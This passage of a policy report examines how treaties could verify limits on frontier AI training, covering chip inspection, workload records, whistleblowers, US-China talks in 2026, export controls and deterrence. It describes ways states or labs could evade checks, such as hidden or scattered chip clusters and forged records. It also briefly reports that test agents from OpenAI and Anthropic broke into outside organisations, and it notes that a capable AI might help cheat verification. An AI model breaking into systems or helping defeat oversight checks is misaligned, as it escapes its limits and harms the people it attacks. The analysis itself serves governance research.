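To keep covering the same capability, a treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold. After three years, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4×10²² at the slow rate, or about 5×10¹⁸ at the fast rate. No inspector could enforce a limit that low, because a single H100 can complete such a run in about three hours. Better chips add to the problem, since the same run takes fewer chips with each new generation.

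The MIRI draft restricts research for this reason, and Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks any halt longer than a few months would need such restrictions. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that anyone can prevent a given capability indefinitely, and think verification should cover the newest systems while the rest of the world prepares its defenses. Their approach needs less policing of research, but it only works if defenses are possible and there is enough time to build them.

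### Watching the known chips

Inspectors at a declared data center could count the chips, check that nobody has swapped any, and compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. Cameras could watch between visits. But nobody can tell by looking at a chip whether it is running a model for customers or training a new one. The MIRI draft's fallback is to switch the chips off, which is reliable but gives up all the benefits of using them.

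Inspectors could learn more from records of computing workloads. In proof-of-learning, a developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training and notes which data it used between them. A verifier then repeats the training for some randomly chosen intervals and checks that the results are nearly the same. *OVIG* (2026) treats this as more direct evidence than anything a verifier can infer from the finished model. However, a developer could forge records that pass this check, and researchers are still working on tests to catch them.

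Cryptographic proofs would be stronger, because they can show that a computation took place as claimed without revealing the data or relying on the hardware's maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026), a review of the options, identifies cost as the main obstacle.

Records can be accurate in everything they include and still omit a computation. Inspectors could look for omissions by comparing a site's power use with what its declared work should need. If their estimate for the 32,000-chip site were off by 5%, the operator could run 1,600 undeclared chips without being detected. Those chips could complete about 5×10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, five times the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban.

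A newer design would make it harder to get the results of such work out of the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on the cables between a data center and the outside world to compute a hash of everything that passes through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, and the verifier can store it without seeing the data. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to a secured facility that checks it against the declared work. Optical splitters let both sides watch the device, so neither has to trust a processor the other supplied.

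The verifier needs to check only a small part of the data. If a fraction f of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding one, and about 700 give a 50% chance.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their device but not yet built it, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. They concede that an operator could still hide information in a model's ordinary output, and that the scheme fails if the building has another communication channel.

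Features built into chips could automate some of the checking. A chip could report its location, sign a record of what it ran, or slow down unless a regulator kept renewing its license. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a separate guard processor in a sealed case, which would erase its secrets if somebody opened the case. It also describes a scheme in which several parties must approve a training run before it starts, but no prototype of that scheme exists.

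Chips that enforce compliance are hard to secure because their owners have unlimited time to tamper with them in private. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security features, according to Baker and colleagues. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust chips that American companies designed, and if those chips needed a license to run, a foreign regulator could shut them off by withdrawing it.

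Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to evaluate an AI system's safety confidentially. Baker and colleagues expect that a skilled attacker could break current versions, so the pilot is better evidence that cooperating parties can use the method than that it would stop a party from cheating.

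### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal any kind of violation, including ones that no instrument was designed to detect. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them would report it. For a team of 20, the chance would be 18%. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore choose a few loyal people and watch them closely, and their decisions to report would not be fully independent.

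Interviews can catch people who would never volunteer information, because a group hiding a violation has to keep its story consistent. Lie detectors add little. The CIA and the National Security Agency use them on all their staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Rewards for reporting violations may work better. A US program for reporting securities fraud pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money the government collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

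The methods also differ in what they expose and in how soon anyone could use them.

| Method | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns how many chips and where, possibly including military sites | Feasible now for new chips, harder for old ones |
| Power and satellite evidence | Little beyond locations and electricity use | Works now for large sites |
| Inspection of data centers | Equipment, layout and unrelated work at the same site | Nuclear and chemical inspections offer models |
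| Workload records | Models, data and code, unless a secured facility does the checking | Needs development |
| Chip features | Little if they work, but a great deal if somebody breaks them | Basic versions exist, secure ones need development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know, unless the questions stay narrow | Ready now |

### Checking what researchers are working on

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could verify a ban on research that improves frontier AI or undermines the other checks. He worked on the MIRI draft and uses it as his example, but leaves open exactly which research governments should ban.

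He considers three kinds of potential violator: secret state projects with good security and hidden data centers; established companies, which are highly skilled but generally obey the law; and academics or small groups who continue the research for ideological reasons. Organizations and people likely to do banned research, for instance because their lawful work is close to it, would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. He thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter at the frontier.

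Scher describes 28 mechanisms in four groups.

| Purpose | Number | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | A small, loyal team with its own chips |
| Monitor declared organizations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, software on work devices, advance registration of research plans | Staff who work elsewhere, or code that fools the AI reviewer |
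| Check what declared chips do | 5 | Review of training code and data, scanning what AI models produce | Undeclared chips |
| Keep research tools from spreading | 3 | Stopping or securing AI models that can do research | Theft by well-resourced states |

Many of these 28 measures have precedents. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows surprise inspections, though no member has ever requested one. Five of the measures are not checks in the usual sense. In one, leaders would declare publicly that secret AI research is a serious offense even when a superior orders it.

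Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for finding secret projects. For declared organizations, he prefers automated review of their code and of how they use AI models, with people looking only at suspicious cases. He also thinks inspectors should review the code for training runs on large monitored clusters. A secret team might discover a better method on a few hidden chips and then want a large cluster to exploit it. Inspectors who knew the existing methods could recognize the new one. Such a review would not catch a team with a large enough cluster of its own.

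The most serious gap is that research needs so little equipment. Scher cites earlier work by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight H100s draw about 11 kW, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The MIRI draft allows up to 16 such chips outside monitored sites, so a researcher could run many of the banned experiments on a legal cluster.

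However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes enough chips to attract attention. Criminal penalties would also discourage most people and investors. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls this speculative. His ranking of the 28 mechanisms is also informal. He warns that governments could use the more intrusive mechanisms for political repression.

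### AI researchers and scattered training

Most of these checks weaken if AI systems do the research. Today a secret project needs scarce experts, any of whom might talk. If an AI model could replace them, the project would need only chips and a few trusted people. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that can automate research.

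Inspectors could scan the work of AI models for banned research, much as companies already scan for misuse. Scher points out that this raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But users can disguise their requests, and running the scan would be much easier for a company than proving to outsiders that it covers everything. A very capable AI might also help someone cheat the checks, which Scher and Thiergart think would be very difficult to prevent.

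Training could also escape monitoring if it were spread over many small sites. Twenty clusters of 16 H100s could together complete 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, if splitting the work didn't slow it down. Each would draw about 22 kW and stay within the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 2,000 such clusters, which would be far harder to supply and organize. Splitting slows training because the sites must exchange data over long distances, but AI companies keep publishing ways to reduce the delay.

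Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett thinks a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks, and lower size limits would mean monitoring many more owners. Scattering the chips is less effective against chip registers and whistleblowers, since the twenty clusters need as many chips as one large site and still need people to run them.

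### What companies could do before a treaty

Companies could start by declaring their training runs to an outside auditor and letting the auditor repeat random parts of them. Several employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no prohibited work is under way, and staff could have a confidential way to contact the auditor. Cloud companies could confirm how many chips each developer rents, which would make it harder for a developer to omit a computation from its declaration. Baker and colleagues recommend voluntary pilots of this kind to find weaknesses in these methods before governments rely on them.

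The evaluators already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of the checking under new agreements. To limit the antitrust risk, they could report only whether each company had complied. Such checks could work fairly well for a limit on training compute among a few known companies, but they would not detect a project outside the pact.

Companies would need the power of states to check compliance. Researchers can buy satellite images, but only governments can require every owner to register its chips, demand electricity records, search buildings, offer asylum to a whistleblower's family or use intelligence agencies. Governments would also have to let a rival inspect some of their own sites, including military data centers. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. AI chips may be harder to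 inspect this way because a military data center can hold many other secrets.

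## What the United States, China and other states will accept

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep talking about the technology. By early December 2026, neither had offered to slow its companies down or to let the other inspect them. A limit on the pace of AI development would also depend on other states, since some supply the chip industry, host large data centers or have companies that publish open-weight models.

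### Three summits in 2026

The two governments had tried to talk about AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the Lima statement as the only concrete AI understanding the two countries had reached by then, and says the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration. The delegations were also badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

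Donald Trump and Xi restarted the effort in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said they had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two countries then took up AI in their economic talks, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed it in New York on September 20 (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

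Trump hosted Xi in Washington later that week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Both governments confirmed the channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The White House said that both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but Reuters reported that China said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and kept calling the forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. More seriously, nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

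Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purposes on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. An American official's expectation before a meeting does not show that Beijing had agreed to share its tests.

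Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention military decisions, so the evidence for that understanding comes from the American side.

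| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue between governments | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it | Not in the Shenzhen account |
| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | AI should stay under human control |
| Joint rules | Trump announced "joint guardrails" without details | Joint work to guard against safety risks |
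| Limits on the pace of development | Trump rejects them | No offer |

The next chance to add to this list is the G20 summit near Miami on December 14 and 15. On December 4, Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20* reported that Trump would probably meet Xi there one-on-one, for the fourth time since May. That meeting may matter more than the summit. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said Washington had hollowed out the G20's agenda. The two presidents will also have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs, because their trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027.

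### What each government says it wants

Trump's main position is that the United States must stay ahead in AI. In Shenzhen he told the other APEC leaders that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In September he had refused to put "brakes" on development and claimed that the United States led by a year or more.

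Trump sounded different when he talked about Xi. After the summit he told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the rules would destroy trillions of dollars of value (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). He may have been inconsistent, or he may be willing to make a narrow bargain with one rival while refusing rules from an international body. The second position would rule out most of the institutions that Altman and others have proposed, but not a two-power deal.

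Xi has called for more cooperation on safety and wider access to the technology. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He has not offered to slow China's AI development. A Chinese state newspaper treated Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold China back, and Chinese policy favors faster adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of putting AI agents and devices into more than 70% of their potential uses by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

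That plan concerns how widely people use AI, not how capable the best models are. In principle, China could spread existing models through its factories and offices while accepting a limit on new ones. But Xi would have to believe that the limit was not designed to keep China in second place, and American officials keep saying that they intend to keep it there. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC in the same interview in which he described the military understanding.

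### Why incidents are easier to discuss than pace

A warning about an accident is useful to the country that sends it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from a test at OpenAI, but if they had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing could have taken the attack for an American operation. A quick explanation might have prevented retaliation. The United States would want to send such a warning even if China never sent one back, so a channel for such warnings doesn't require much trust.

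Talks on testing methods require a little more trust, because a government that explains how it checks a model for cyberattack skills may also reveal what its own models can do. Still, both sides can decide how much to share, stop at any time, and continue developing AI at full speed while they talk. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation of this kind alongside competition.

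If one country kept to a limit on the pace of AI development while its rival secretly continued, it could not recover the lost months by leaving the agreement. The United States and China would need a way to measure progress, a baseline and inspectors before they could safely adopt such a limit, but they can use a hotline without any of these.

The modest measures may still help with the harder ones. Officials who have exchanged several incident reports will know whom to call and whether the other side's reports are accurate. But a hotline doesn't help if one side refuses to answer, as when China's defense minister declined a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

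### Doubts about compliance and military value

The United States and China can each point to promises the other has not kept. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun before the agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. China was a party to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Trump abandoned in 2018. The Geneva talks on AI also ended when the American government changed.

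Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. US rules bar the export of these chips to China. The post is weak evidence, and some of the chips may have been used in data centers outside China. But if American officials believe the claim, they will expect China to evade a treaty as well.

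AI's military value makes limits harder to agree on because neither side can be sure that a pause would leave the balance of power unchanged. On September 30, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The Shenzhen understanding would at most restrict how commanders use such systems, not their development. Even that is uncertain because Bessent described the understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then said that no "major military operation" should start without a person. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but not the second. "Involved" could also mean anything from planning an attack to approving a machine's plan in a few seconds. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge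 of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

The understanding also adds little to what the US military had already accepted. A Pentagon directive dating from 2012 calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. This probably made agreement easier. Both armed forces would have to give up much more if they stopped developing a militarily useful model.

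### Who gives up more

Any limit would start from unequal positions. Suppose American developers have 100 units of computing power for training and Chinese developers have 20. If both sides freeze at current levels, the Americans keep their fivefold advantage. If both accept a ceiling of 20 units, the Americans give up 80% of theirs and the Chinese give up nothing, at least at first. Each government would call the version that favors its rival unfair.

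The naval powers faced the same problem in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States. Japan accepted this, but the ratio became a national grievance and was one reason it later left the treaty. An AI agreement could use a ratio that changes over time, or compensate the weaker side with something else it wants, most obviously chips.

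### Chips as an offer and as a grievance

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. The most advanced chip China can buy with a license is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese companies also get computing power by renting it in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by Singh, estimates that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

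On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. Under its new rule, exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit applies to one data center or to several that share work, and it can cover chips already in place if the center starts to serve such customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

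Twelve million units equal the maximum output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the working speed assumed earlier for an H100, 750 of them would complete about 2.3×10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore allows a good deal of research and the training of smaller models, but it makes the largest runs difficult unless a company can rent from some 43 data centers without any of the operators learning that they are all helping to train the same model.

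The rule also requires exporters to keep records of how a data center checks who owns its customers, and to treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. Inspectors checking a joint limit under a treaty would want the same records, but the United States currently collects them to restrain China, so Beijing has little reason to help make them accurate.

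The controls could be a valuable bargaining tool, since Washington could offer to relax them in return for limits it can verify. It may have to make that offer soon. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips. He also thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If he is right about both, Beijing is willing to accept worse hardware for years to avoid depending on American permission. A promise of more chips would then win fewer concessions than American negotiators might hope.

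China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes the Chinese trade scholar He Weiwen as saying the United States needs to deal with the negative factors it has introduced. The rule did not prevent the Shenzhen meeting or the reported understanding on military decisions. This suggests that Beijing can keep accident prevention separate from the chip dispute, though it would find that much harder with a limit on development.

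Export controls have conflicting effects for anyone who wants a pause. They slow China down, which gives American developers more room to hold back, but they also make China less likely to agree to hold back itself.

### Domestic politics

The American government is divided over chips. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this announcement as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Bessent's Treasury therefore leads both the talks with China and the restrictions that China most dislikes, which could make a deal easier to arrange. Allegations that Nvidia's chips reached China through a company in Singapore have made any concession on chips harder to defend at home.

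Trump also has less control over Congress after Republican losses in the November midterm elections. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, or 67 votes if every senator takes part. Trump could sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president could also abandon it without the Senate. George Chen, a consultant cited in Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the United States and China to start with agricultural trade because it is easier than AI and would help Trump in farming states.

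Xi faces no comparable vote. His government can order Chinese companies to comply with a deal, and it could hide a violation more easily because China has no independent press to investigate it. Both leaders also have to justify a slowdown to people who expect AI to produce growth. Bessent gave Americans another reason to oppose a slowdown when he told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that stronger American models are the best defense. His claim about where attacks come from is inaccurate, because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic both broke into outside organizations in 2026.

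### The European Union and the chip suppliers

The European Union would be the largest regulator outside a deal between the United States and China. Its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. These duties apply to American and Chinese companies that offer such models in Europe, but like other market rules, they do little to constrain a model that a company uses only internally. The EU would probably find common tests easy to accept because it needs such tests to apply its own law, but it has made no comparable start on limiting how fast AI is developed.

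Europe also has influence through the Netherlands, whose government has never allowed ASML to sell its best chipmaking machines to China. Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, South Korea makes much of their memory, and Japan supplies materials and equipment. No one could enforce a limit on chip production without the cooperation of these four governments.

States that supply advanced chips or the equipment to make them, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, have less reason than the United States to accept an agreement on advanced AI. China accounted for more than a third of the Dutch equipment maker ASML's sales in 2024, and Taiwan's government sees its chip industry as one reason for other countries to care about its security. A deal that Washington and Beijing made without consulting these states could require them to give up income and protection in return for safety benefits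 that everyone would receive. They could reasonably demand a vote on the rules, compensation, or both. The MIRI draft treaty gives them neither a permanent vote nor a guarantee of compensation.

### States that want access

Many governments worry more about getting too little AI than about getting it too quickly. India, for example, is one of the largest users of AI but has difficulty obtaining advanced technology and the most powerful models. In 2024 it launched a program worth 10,372 crore rupees (more than $1 billion) to build its own computing capacity and models. According to the Daily Jagran, India prefers flexible rules adapted to local needs over strict, uniform ones. A fixed limit on training would seem unfair to a government that has only just begun to build its own models.

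The November chip rule may add to this resentment. It requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the United States sees a higher risk that companies there will pass them on. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt, so a US cloud provider in Malaysia could get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. The rule covers Singapore even though it leads some of the joint testing that an agreement would rely on. Indonesia has joined the AI organization that China founded, and Brazil reportedly has too.

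Xi has offered these countries an alternative by promising developing nations help with AI and proposing an open-source community for the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and Indonesia. They would find a US-China agreement to slow down more acceptable if it left existing models available and gave them cheaper access. These steps would reduce the pressure to build independently but would not satisfy a government that wants its own frontier developer.

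### How long a pause could hold

A pause that does not include the developers of open-weight models can last only a limited time, since anyone with enough chips can continue training a published model. Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models. According to Singh, a source at one leading Chinese laboratory said they fear that Washington will restrict or ban these models. A ban could keep American businesses from using them but would not stop their development or remove copies elsewhere.

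The research group Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, open or closed, had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead over China at four to eight months, but this estimate rests more on judgment. Benchmarks may also overstate how well a model does in practical work, so the true lag could be longer.

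If the leaders stop and the others continue at their present speed, the others catch up after a time equal to the lag. If the leaders only slow down, catching up takes longer because the leaders are still advancing. With a lag of L months and leaders who continue at a fraction f of their old speed, it takes L/(1 − f) months.

| Lag | Leaders stop | Leaders go at half speed | Leaders go at three-quarter speed |
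|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

These estimates are probably low, because outsiders would have less to copy during a pause. That is partly why the AI Futures Project expects China to need about a year to catch up after a complete American stop. Tighter chip controls could add more time. But a laggard that expected the leaders to resume might spend much more to pass them before they did.

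The last row is close to what Trump claims. If the United States is a year or more ahead, it could stop for about a year, or work at half speed for two, and still be level with China. His claim is therefore a better argument for a short slowdown than against one. He would presumably answer that he wants to stay ahead, not just avoid falling behind.

At any of these speeds, the extra time the leaders gain before the others catch up equals the lag. With a lag of seven months, for example, the leaders can work at half speed for 14 months, but they would have made the same progress in seven months at full speed, so they gain only seven. American developers acting alone could therefore get the one or two extra years that Amodei wants for safety research only if the lag is 12 to 24 months. A delay longer than the lag would require China to take part and Chinese developers to stop publishing the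 weights of their most capable models. That would be a large concession from Xi, who has made open-source AI part of his appeal to developing countries.

### Deterrence without an agreement

Governments that cannot agree might still restrain each other by threats, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that major powers would sabotage any rival's project to build AI that could dominate them, and that this threat would deter every state from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

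Sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference with a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally to bombing. Hendrycks and his colleagues think this situation largely exists already, since large data centers are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make it more stable by stating which actions would provoke a response and by building data centers away from cities. They also recommend keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and strengthening each country's own chip supply.

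MAIM is attractive because it requires no signed agreement and no trust between states. In the race between two developers, it makes racing alone less appealing, because the racer expects to lose the project before benefiting from it. The MIRI draft also permits attacks on forbidden projects, but only to enforce limits that members have agreed on, whereas under MAIM each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

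The main criticism, made in Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a state cannot reliably tell when that happens. A breakthrough in AI may be a new method run on chips that already serve customers, which is harder to recognize than a missile launch.

Alarms about rare events, such as a rival's bid for dominance, are often false even when intelligence agencies are fairly good. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival makes a real bid in ten years out of 200. The agencies notice eight of the ten bids but also raise a false alarm in one ordinary year out of ten, so 19 of their 27 alarms, or about 70%, are false. A government that attacked after every alarm would mostly be attacking normal research, possibly in a country with nuclear weapons, but if it waited for better evidence it might wait too long.

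Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence does not need certainty. A developer that sees a fair chance of losing a $100 billion data center may hold back even if its rival's spies are unreliable. This is a good argument for the largest and most visible projects, but a weaker one for secret projects. It does little to address open-weight models, which have no single data center to attack once people have downloaded them.

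MAIM would therefore work better with some of what an agreement provides. Shared definitions of a forbidden project would make the threat clearer, inspections would reduce false alarms, and the September incident channel would let an accused government explain itself before anyone attacked.
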